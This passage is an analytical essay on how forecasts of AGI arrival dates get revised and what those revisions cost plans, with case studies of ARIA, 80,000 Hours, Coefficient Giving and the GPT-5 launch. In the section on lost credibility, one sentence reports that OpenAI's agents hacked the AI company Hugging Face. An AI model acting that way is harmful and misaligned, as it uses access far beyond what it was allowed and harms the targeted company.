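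Other groups differ widely. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test, while *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that people's expectations about their own wages moved about five times as much as they should. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters share this habit, they will revise too much in response to routine test scores and too little in response to the rare result that should change their plans.

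### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts

The movement test does not account for forecasters' reasons, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have recorded theirs. The table sorts the main reasons AI Futures Project lists for forecast changes up to the end of 2025.

| Kind of reason | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| News about AI | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* (November 2025) | Faster progress than he expected on mathematics and general-knowledge tests (July 2022); probably GPT-4 (January 2024); high scores on a test of AI research skills (December 2024) |
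| New or corrected models and arguments | An argument that Lifland was helping to develop (February 2025) | Early and final versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model (December 2024, April 2025); corrections to it (July 2025); early results from its successor (November 2025) |
| Other people | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) | Time spent around people with shorter timelines (mid-2024) |
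| Forgotten, at least in part | – | January 2024; mid-2024 |

The sorting is rough because a forecaster's main reason for a change can depend on another reason. Kokotajlo credited his February 2025 change mainly to the new argument, but added that it had probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions. One such event was a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

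An ideal forecaster revises her forecast only when she gets new evidence, because she has already worked out everything her existing evidence implies. Real forecasters also find mistakes in their models, and they should fix them even if that makes their forecast date less steady. A forecaster who suspects that her model contains errors can widen her distribution to allow for them. If she expects the corrections to move her forecast earlier or later on average, she should make that adjustment now.

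The influence of other people is harder to judge. Lifland may have learnt something from colleagues with shorter timelines, or he may have just drifted towards their view. If he knew beforehand that he would spend months with them and probably end up closer to their view, he was in the same position as the nervous flyer. He should have shortened his timelines early if he expected to learn something from them, and resisted the drift if he didn't. He has also forgotten some of his reasons for changing his mind, and nobody can assess those.

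People often change their forecasts because they have thought harder, but they do that thinking when a splashy event sends them back to the question, as Kokotajlo observes in a comment that Alexander quotes. He went almost two years without updating his own forecast on one Metaculus question. A forecast left alone for that long can jump when the forecaster revisits it, even if that week's news was minor. Thinking harder also does not always settle a view. A commenter on AI Futures Project's April 2026 update first placed their forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved them slightly later after looking again and admitted that their views were not very stable on reflection.

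A forecast can also move because the forecaster changes the definition of the event. Alexander counts four reasons for Cotra's move from about 2050 to 2040. He attributes one and a half of them to language models that were more impressive than she had expected, and another one and a half to corrected inputs, such as an overestimate of what computing cost in 2020. The remaining reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI, which makes the date earlier without any change in what she expected AI to do.

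### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Another way to judge the revisions is by how much events surprised people. Epoch AI checked the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people gave the website AI Digest around the start of that year. Most of the respondents were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time the survey opened.

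| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
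| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests, but their forecasts were too high on software and too low on the other two, especially cybersecurity. Their largest miss was revenue, partly because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, which is still far too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

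People who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted faster progress on the tests than people with longer timelines did. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. A year of results therefore gave neither group much reason to move towards the other's view. They may disagree more about what test scores mean than about the scores themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

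This fits Lifland's explanation for his own revision. Between April and November 2025, he moved his median to a date four years later, and he attributed the change largely to corrected and rebuilt models. For someone who shared the survey's median forecasts, the year's test scores would not have justified so large a change, and the revenue figures would, if anything, have supported earlier dates.

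### Whether AI timelines move too much

Median dates alone cannot show whether a forecaster revised too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could come from a sound forecaster if we don't know how uncertain she was, and medians are constrained even less. If we do know her uncertainty, the squared changes in her expected date should add up, on average, to the variance of her original distribution by the time AGI arrives. A standard deviation of ten years means a variance of 100, enough for 16 changes of two and a half years each. Ten years is not too high a figure for Kokotajlo, whose 80% interval spanned more than two decades. His published dates are medians, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a change of two and a half years was excessive.

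Lifland's earlier record is weak evidence that his first forecast was too late and that he revised it too cautiously. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, even though the passage of time was pushing it later. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen. Lifland has said that he badly underestimated progress on the tests he was watching. AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is also a poor example of excess volatility, since the group's dates barely moved and its forecasters became somewhat more confident.

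The Metaculus crowd's forecasts are the best candidate for excess movement. Alexander reports that the median on the easier of the site's two questions about general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for almost no reason he could find, and fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its PaLM model. One user defended the 2022 drop by arguing that the results, though predictable, had still removed uncertainty. That is a fair defence of a modest change in probability, which can move the median a long way when a crowd spreads its probability thinly over many decades. The 15-year rise is harder to defend. Elapsed time would explain only a year or two of it, although a change in who was forecasting might explain more.

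A proper test would need repeated probabilities for a fixed event, and hardly anyone has published those. Kokotajlo's early figures for 2040 and Lifland's for 2036 each record a single rise of about ten percentage points. Together, these rises amount to movement (the sum of squared changes) of about 0.02, while Augenblick and Rabin recommend at least 3 before relying on their pooled test. Asking a thousand people every month for their probability of AGI by 2030 would soon produce enough movement, but their forecasts would not be independent, because everyone would be reacting to the same news and the same outcome would settle every forecast.

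## The argument that a plan tied to one date is fragile whatever the true date

Sound forecasters revise their dates, so a planner cannot avoid revisions by finding a better forecaster. The argument against tying a plan to one date starts from that fact. It has four premises:

1. The planner fits the plan to one date.
2. Forecasters will revise the date.
3. Each change of plan costs something.
4. The planner pays for these changes even if the first date was right all along.

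If all four are true, a planner who follows the forecast can lose heavily even when it ends up correct. She could avoid those losses by sticking to the first date whatever the news, but then she is betting that this date is right. If it is, she loses nothing, so a plan tied to one date does not do badly at every true date. The argument supports only the narrower claim that she has no safe way to handle such a plan before anyone knows the true date.

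### Whether the premises hold

People do fit plans to one date, sometimes for good reasons. JJ Hepburn, in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, imagines someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30. Hepburn thinks being late is much worse than being early, and so takes the 10% date as the deadline for solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. Allowing five years to put a solution into practice leaves ten years to find one. Because projects overrun, Hepburn halves that to five years, even though the median arrival date is 30 years away.

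A target built this way magnifies revisions to the forecast. If the 10% date moved from 15 years away to 12, the same steps would leave seven years and then three and a half. The forecast would shorten by a fifth, and the working time by nearly a third. Hepburn's numbers are only illustrative. One reader replied that most safety plans should involve developing a theory now and adapting it as AI systems grow. Such a plan depends much less on the date.

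Judging by their record, forecasters will almost certainly revise their dates, but many revisions are too small to matter. A planner with a ten-year project has no reason to reorganise it because a median forecast has moved by three months.

The effort a change takes depends on how far the work has gone. Changing the dates in *AI 2027* would have taken minutes in the first outline but a lot of rewriting by the near-final draft, as a co-author recalled in a comment on Ord's Forethought essay. A change can also be worthwhile in itself, as when a new forecast prompts someone to drop a project that was weak from the start.

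A forecast that returns to its first date does not refund any of this, as Ben found after closing his training course.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner loses 4 points each time she changes her plan, and 2 points for each year between the date her final plan assumes and the true date. She can follow every revision, hold to 2030 throughout, or choose a broad plan. The broad plan needs no changes but always loses 5 points, because it is never the best plan for the true date.

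| Forecasts, in order | True date | Follow the forecast | Hold to 2030 | Broad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2027, 2033, 2030 | 2030 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2030, 2027, 2033, 2027 | 2027 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 2030, 2033 | 2033 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If the true date is 2030, the first and last forecasts are correct, but the follower is still set back by three changes of plan and finishes with the plan she started with. If the true date is 2027, her last forecast is exactly right and she does worst of all. She comes out ahead only when the forecast changes once and stays correct afterward.

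The broad plan has the smallest loss in only one of the three cases. A planner who thought the cases equally likely would expect a loss of 4 from holding to 2030, 5 from the broad plan and more than 9 from following. On these numbers alone, holding to 2030 looks best.

But in these cases AI never arrives more than three years from 2030, and real forecasts cover a far wider range of dates. Holding to the planned date does worse than the broad plan once that date is, on average, more than two and a half years from the true one. Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026 gave at least a 10% chance to dates after 2050, which are 20 years or more past the end of 2030, and roughly another 14% to dates at least six years past it. Those two groups alone bring the average gap to about 2.8 years, so on his forecast the broad plan would do better than holding to the end of 2030.

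That result assumes that a plan ready 20 years early does twice as much harm as one ready ten years early, which is doubtful, since both may be equally out of date. It also assumes that a broad plan would still do only 5 units of harm if the true date were 2050, and some people doubt that any plan works over such a wide range of dates.

A bigger problem is that the example treats a year late as no worse than a year early. A safeguard ready three years early may need some updating, while one ready three years late may be worthless. Suppose instead that each year late adds 10 to a plan's penalty and each year early adds 1. If AI arrives in 2027, holding to 2030 has a penalty of 30, much worse than the follower's 12. If AI arrives in 2033, holding has a penalty of only 3, and following has 4. Both comparisons are now the reverse of what they were in the original example, and the broad plan,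 if its penalty is still 5, is easily the best for 2027.

An early target also makes sense when being late does more harm than being early. With these numbers, moving the target a year earlier avoids a loss of 10 if AI arrives before it and adds a loss of 1 if AI arrives after it. The move is worth making until the chance of arrival before the target falls to one in eleven, or about 9%. Hepburn's 10% date would be the best single date for someone who thinks a year late is nine times as bad as a year early. An early target may do even less harm if another commenter on the Forethought essay is right that work aimed at short timelines usually carries over well to long ones, and better than the reverse. However, the 10% date also moves with the news, so a planner who follows it still incurs losses from changing plans.

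The example also leaves out lead time. If a planner's measures take three years to prepare, a planner who switches in 2026 to a plan for 2027 does the work of switching and still won't have the measures ready in time.

### Revisions as information

Revisions carry information that a planner can always ignore, as Ben could have, so on this view she should welcome every one. When the forecast moves once, to 2033, and stays right, she is better off for having followed it. Some revisions have been worth acting on. In 2025 Todd wrote that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans, though he advised against adjusting them month by month.

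All this is true, but it does not tell the planner which revisions to act on. In the case where the true date is 2030, each of the follower's changes looked worthwhile when she made it. She lost 4 on each move, but she expected to save 6 by moving from 2030 to 2027, 12 by moving on to 2033, and 6 by returning to 2030. Her mistake was to assume that each new date was final. If she had thought a return to 2030 was as likely as the date staying at 2027, the first move would have been as likely to lose 6 as to save 6, and she would have had no reason to give up 4 to make it.

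She should therefore keep reading forecasts, but weigh the benefits of changing her plan, across all the dates she thinks possible, against the drawbacks. This is harder in an organisation, where staff and funders read the same news and may press for a response.

### Nervous production schedules

Manufacturers had a similar problem long before anyone planned around AGI. Many use material requirements planning (MRP), software that works backwards from a schedule of finished goods to decide which parts to make or buy, and when. Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, describe how firms in uncertain markets redo the schedule periodically. This can cause what engineers call nervousness, which Greenwood (2001), in *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System*, defines as constant change in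 the schedules for production and bought parts. A small change can spread, because a new date for a finished machine alters the dates for its motor and the motor's wire.

Research on nervousness helps to answer the objection that volatility is just another name for uncertainty, because how often a plan changes also depends on the planner's rule for responding to new forecasts. The objection is partly right, since the movement in a sound forecaster's estimates matches, on average, the uncertainty she removes.

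*Analytical Planning Stability Research* (Inderfurth, 2024) reviews mathematical results on three rules for ordering stock when demand varies at random. Under the batch rule, a firm orders in batches of a fixed size whenever stock falls to a set level. Under the top-up rule, it orders at the same point, but enough to restore stock to a higher level. Under the calendar rule, it tops up at fixed intervals. The table below gives a stability score for each rule, which is 100% if replanning never changes whether the coming period has an order. For the batch and top-up rules, the score is for the least stable order size.

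| Rule | Highly variable demand | Less variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 57% | 87% |
| Top-up | 45% | 61% |
| Calendar | 100% | 100% |

More variable demand makes the batch and top-up plans less stable. But at the same level of variability, a firm's stability score could be 45% or 100%, depending on its rule. Under the calendar rule, the size of each order still changes, and Inderfurth warns that the rule is inflexible and may cost more.

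By the same mathematics, raising the stock level at which a firm reorders makes shortages less likely but does not affect how often the plan changes. Hepburn's early target is a similar safety margin, because it protects against being late but does not make the plan more stable.

The usual remedy is to freeze the nearest part of the schedule and revise only what comes later. Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986) simulated five remedies in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*. Under most conditions the best were freezing and adding a charge for each change, which discourages changes with little benefit. Extra stock was not worth its cost. They did not test uncertain demand, but *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* did, also in simulation. As the frozen part of the schedule lengthened to cover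 the whole lead time from first parts to finished product, freezing reduced both instability and cost more than extra stock or smaller orders for parts did.

Freezing a production schedule can raise costs, because the firm goes on making things it no longer needs. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) simulated this in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*. Freezing up to half of the planning period raised costs only marginally over a wide range of conditions. Freezing particular orders worked better than freezing a particular stretch of time.

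A safety institute could copy this by promising to finish its current course without committing to enrol another class. Under that rule, Ben would have kept his first students through the scare of 2026. But a factory that freezes the wrong schedule loses some money and can do better next month, whereas transformative AI arrives once, and a three-year freeze could take up all the time left before it does. Average demand also never changes in the models Inderfurth reviews, while a forecast of AI can change permanently. An institute would therefore have more need than a factory for a way to break the freeze when the news is strong enough.

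### Plans that may not need a date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that a plan that has to change with every new forecast was a poor choice from the start. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the danger is too great and too near, so they should pick work that makes sense on almost any timeline. Her main example is a pause, because the demand stays the same whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

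She has seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster. She says the new project is probably worse, because otherwise they would already have been doing it. They are wrong to act as if only work finished before the median date counts.

Suppose a protest network would persuade 100 people to call their representatives in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. Its organisers expect AI in two years, so they switch to a social media campaign that produces 200 calls a year but takes six months to set up. Both approaches yield 100 calls after one year and 300 after two, so the switch gains nothing even if the forecast is right. If AI takes three years, the network would produce 700 calls and the campaign 500. A campaign that produced 300 calls a year would be ahead at the end of every year, so Elmore's argument depends on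 the faster project being worse.

Several people replied to Elmore that even a campaign for a pause depends on dates. A commenter called tlevin asked whether the current US administration would make the main decisions, and whether the decision-makers would remember what campaigners said in 2025. Another, OscarD, pointed out that someone who specialises in party politics should lean towards Republicans if AI is likely before January 2029. These replies don't affect the goal of a pause, but they suggest that campaigners need some idea of the date to choose their methods.

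One exchange concerned when to ask for the pause. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pushing too early could spoil the chance of agreement later, when progress is fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore called attempts to time the request "too galaxy-brained". She expects the campaign to gain influence over time, and thinks a frightening accident will build support for a pause only if people have already heard of the idea.

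The main question is whether using political influence depletes it. If influence grows with use, campaigners should start now on any timeline, but if it runs down, they need to know roughly when to use it. A commenter who sided with Elmore cited research in which US presidents who got laws passed found it easier to pass more. That research is about successes, though, and a campaign that asks for a pause and fails may not gain influence in the same way.

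Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher then working at OpenAI, had made a broader version of Elmore's case in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away rather than a hundred. But he thought most of the necessary work stays the same for timelines between those extremes, including better risk assessment, serious regulation and coordination among AI developers. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but found that being right had not helped them prepare much.

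A commenter, Carl, objected that spending is different. Doubling the chance that AGI arrives within ten years doubles the amount worth paying for a result that is useful only in that case. Brundage agreed that buying computing power or funding a favoured AI company might depend more on timelines than his policy examples did. He has since come to value forecasts more, because he thinks most policymakers will not act until they see the situation as urgent. This is a reason to publish forecasts, but it does not change his list of useful work.

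Whether a change in a forecast should change a decision depends partly on the size of the change. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, replying to Elmore, thought the difference between two, five and twenty years mattered, but that finer distinctions often did not. David Manheim said that a policy to deal with 90% unemployment would be the same whether the crisis was five or seven years away. He may be right about what the law should contain, but a legislature that needs six years to pass it would be in time only if the crisis was seven years away.

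### The case for a target year

Planning for a whole distribution of possible dates may be more than one person can manage. In a debate about AI governance in 2022 and 2023, one side accepted that large funders should do it but thought it too demanding for individuals and most organisations. It argued that they should instead aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year, and study what the world is likely to look like then.

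Critics answered that when the median forecast moves by two years, the probability that AGI arrives by any given year changes by only a few percentage points, which is rarely enough to justify a new plan.

The critics' claim about those percentages is stronger when the median is further away. If a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, moving her median from ten years away to eight raises her probability of arrival by any given date by at most about eight points. Moving it from four years away to two raises her probability of arrival within four years from 50% to 75%. The critics' claim was therefore stronger in 2022, when many published medians were decades away, than it is for someone who accepts the short forecasts of late 2026.

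A target year does the least harm as a deadline for finishing something that will keep its value, such as a method for testing AI systems that would be as useful in 2035 as in 2029. Such a deadline gives a researcher the focus that defenders of target years want, without making her plan depend on when advanced AI arrives.

Someone who leaves university because they think nothing after 2029 will matter is betting that advanced AI will arrive early. Elmore has met people who think a PhD is obviously out of the question, as if a student could achieve nothing before graduating. Todd, replying to her, estimated that people can gain about ten times as much influence by building up skills, organisations or movements into the 2030s. If he is right, even a 20% chance of being in time would make building up first worth twice as much as acting at once, not counting anything achieved along the way.

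Organisations can face a version of the same choice that is harder to undo. Suppose a funder badly wants a new institute, and the only available founders are good but not ideal. If her target year is before 2030, she should probably back them now, but if it is later, she could wait a few years for better candidates. A target year lets her decide quickly. But if she backs them and the forecast then moves to 2035, she can't take back the years they have spent building the institute, and better founders may not want to start a second one beside it.

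## What changing forecasts have cost real plans

Organisations seldom publish their reasons for changing a plan. A British research agency, a careers charity and a large philanthropic funder have done so, and each named faster AI progress or shorter timelines among its reasons. White House officials also declared short forecasts wrong in August 2025, after a disappointing product launch. These public cases show what kinds of harm a revision can cause, but not how common such harm is. An institute that quietly dropped a project after a month of bad news would leave no record to examine, and neither would one that ignored the news and did well. A survey asking many grant-makers and job-seekers what they changed after each revision would give a much better estimate.

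### Abandoned work

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, stopped a project because AI was improving faster than the agency had expected. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work, such as running energy networks, with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, up to five teams would first share £1m and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One non-profit would then receive £18m to develop the machine learning the programme required.

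ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications for the £18m were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, wrote that for a year every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop, so he saw much less value in a separate team. He had already concluded that he would probably reject every applicant.

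The project depended on a specialist team developing these abilities before the AI companies did. It did not depend on a date for AGI, and Dalrymple gave none, so a planner who searched ARIA's documents for an arrival date would have missed this weakness.

The known loss is small. The proposal phase used about 5% of the money set aside for the two phases, and the teams that took part lost the time they had put in. ARIA still had £18m to spend on something else. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the money went to open-source tools for proving that software and other designs made by AI are correct.

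ARIA's decision is the best example here of a revision that worked out, though the evidence is incomplete. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help, a task the testers estimated would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. As Dalrymple expected, AI companies did go on to build models that program well. But the test involved ordinary programming rather than mathematical proof, and nobody can say what the £18m team would have added.

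ARIA changed course partly for political reasons. The programme's founders had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann writes that a timely consensus became less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

ARIA can now change direction more cheaply. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, cybersecurity teams can apply at any time, ARIA makes decisions every quarter, and funded teams work in eight-week cycles. Dropping one of those projects after a cycle or two would waste far less money than cancelling an £18m award halfway through.

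The careers charity 80,000 Hours also cut back some of its work because of shorter timelines. In 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build up effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible. The forecast was only one reason for the change. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it saw a chance to influence AGI before governments settled the rules.

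It limited the disruption from switching by considering how much each activity took away from work on AI. The job board could keep listing jobs outside AI because adding them took little effort, but every article on another subject would take up writers' time that it needed for AI. It also went ahead with a general career guide because the text was nearly finished and it had a book deal.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts to later dates that autumn, 80,000 Hours had no reason to reverse course, because AGI by 2030 was still plausible on both forecasts. A plan that relies on a date being plausible is more stable than one that relies on a median, but it is also harder to correct, because a date can stay plausible through almost any revision to the forecast.

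The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team does not count as a cost of revised forecasts, because neither of the explanations reported for it involves one. In 2023 OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human and then use it to solve the rest, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Blaze reported.

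### Late starts

The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed roughly $50m to technical AI safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that it had expanded its AI safety work too slowly and was now trying to catch up (Berger, 2025). He blamed trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also admitted that the organisation had been slow to recognise how AI progress was making technical research more valuable. As models improved, researchers could test warnings that had previously been theoretical.

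A mistaken forecast of when transformative AI would arrive explains little of this delay. In 2016 Karnofsky, Berger's co-founder, gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, similar to the later forecast that Lifland borrowed. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate a decade earlier, and she ran the technical safety grants until she changed roles in 2024. The funder therefore expanded slowly even though it had an up-to-date forecast from one of its own staff.

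Money and staffing also held it back. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grants on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff had only doubled. The funder's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and it paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023.

The same review describes another late start, on lead poisoning, where AI forecasts played no part. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a report on the problem that came out in 2021, but it didn't begin working on it in earnest for another two and a half years. Each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable. A funder with this habit might well have been late on AI safety even if nobody had revised their AI forecasts.

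By 2026 Coefficient Giving was moving much faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved one $10m grant 12 days after the first conversation.

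Shorter timelines were the first of Coefficient Giving's two reasons for speeding up its spending. Nobody can yet say what the extra grants have achieved, but the funder seems to have avoided the disruption of following every forecast revision. It doubled its spending in 2025, even though Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved to later dates that year, and it thinks most of its work is worth doing on long timelines too. If it had cut its grants that autumn, the organisations it supports might have laid off staff and then had to hire again in 2026. Coefficient Giving points out that these organisations need time to recruit and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

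Its second reason is that it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. The same funder had already been wrong about a similar forecast, when it expected the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, to give away tens of billions of dollars. While money seemed plentiful, it helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. FTX collapsed in late 2022, and the funder later asked for the building to be put up for sale. Berger thinks the purchase damaged the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. This time the funder acknowledges that it does not know how much money will come or when, and says it still turns down many good proposals.

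### Lost credibility

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, after months of high expectations. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by late August Altman was saying "AGI" was not a useful term.

Within days of the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, announced that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced, he argued against the idea of a rapid take-off, in which one company's AI improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He pointed out that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. That was fair evidence that no company had pulled away so far, but much weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive, because several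 companies could reach it within months of each other. Sacks also allowed that the situation could change, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, writing that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively proven wrong.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the launch would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent to policymakers. It partly blamed the name "GPT-5", which OpenAI could have saved for one of the bigger models it had signalled were coming. It argued that people took a modest release with a grand name as a sign that AI was slowing down, although AI capabilities were still advancing fast.

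It is hard to tell how much this changed policy. Berger's March 2025 review describes how politicians lost interest in AI safety during 2024, well before GPT-5 launched, as an organised lobby against regulation emerged and the economic stakes grew. The launch may have given officials a new argument for a position they already held.

The US government's position had shifted by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord does not show that Trump had accepted short timelines, because he still promised never to "stifle" AI and signed it after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. But an official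 who took Krishnan's advice in 2025 and put off preparing for very advanced AI would have lost a year.

The *AI 2027* forecasters lost credibility with Krishnan too. After Kokotajlo moved his date later, Gary Marcus described Krishnan in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* as angry at having been misled. Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start, so he is not a neutral witness. Krishnan also had GPT-5 as a reason to reject short timelines, so it is hard to say how much credibility the forecasters lost because of the revision itself.

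Anthropic could lose more, because it gave its date to the government directly. In March 2025 it advised the White House science office on AI policy and predicted "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares three versions of this prediction:

| Where it appeared | How firm it was |
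|---|---|
| An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Could come as early as 2026, but could take much longer |
| Anthropic's formal submission | Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |

The blog post attributed its firm forecast to Amodei's essay, which was far more cautious. Someone who read only the post could reasonably feel misled if 2027 passed without powerful AI.

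In late 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. It proposed judging Anthropic's prediction in July 2027 and urged the company to admit any mistake. Forecasts have since moved earlier, so 6% may now look too low.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a target of automated AI research by March 2028. He warned that such dates might be quite wrong, and also said that the company plans and organises itself around them. The warning protects OpenAI's reputation if the date slips, but the company would still have to rearrange any work that depends on that date.

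### Broken coordination

When an organisation changes its plans, it can also disrupt other people's. ARIA's applicants prepared for a competition that ended without a winner. ARIA paid for the proposal phase, but the teams still lost months they might have spent on other research.

80,000 Hours warned that the subjects it was leaving would become more neglected. It suggested somebody might start a new organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security, and pointed to existing groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers. A new service would take time to set up, and people choosing a career in the meantime would have less help. Its founders would also have to guess how long 80,000 Hours would stay away. If the charity returned to these subjects after two years, they could be competing with a much better-known adviser.

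To reduce this uncertainty, a reader called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly promise to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity had already said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong and revisit its priorities after 2025, but would need fairly strong reasons to change its overall approach. That reluctance makes the charity easier to rely on from month to month, but without stated conditions, people outside it cannot tell what news would lead it to return to its broader work.

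## Robust decision making: choosing plans that hold up across arrival dates

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for finding plans that do acceptably under many forecasts, for planners who can't rely on any single one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it around 2000 for problems such as climate change, where people neither know nor agree how likely each future is. They call this condition deep uncertainty. AI arrival dates seem to qualify, since well-informed forecasters still disagree by decades.

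Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. Some staff favoured combat simulations, and in 1982, while British ships were sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict how the fighting would go. They declined because they thought the simulations gave insight rather than predictions. Analysts who use RDM accept that a model may predict poorly. They run it many times under different assumptions and look for plans that work under most of them.

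### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

RDM borrows from an older RAND method, assumption-based planning. The US Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future. After the Cold War, *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argued that no single future was very likely any more. It advised planners to start from the assumptions behind their existing plan, which they could examine.

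Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps using the example of planning a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The planner first lists what the dinner depends on, such as a free evening for both people, a table, dry weather and a working car. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan fails without it, and vulnerable if events could overturn it. The other person's company is load-bearing in either case, but it is fairly safe on a spouse's birthday and vulnerable on a first date.

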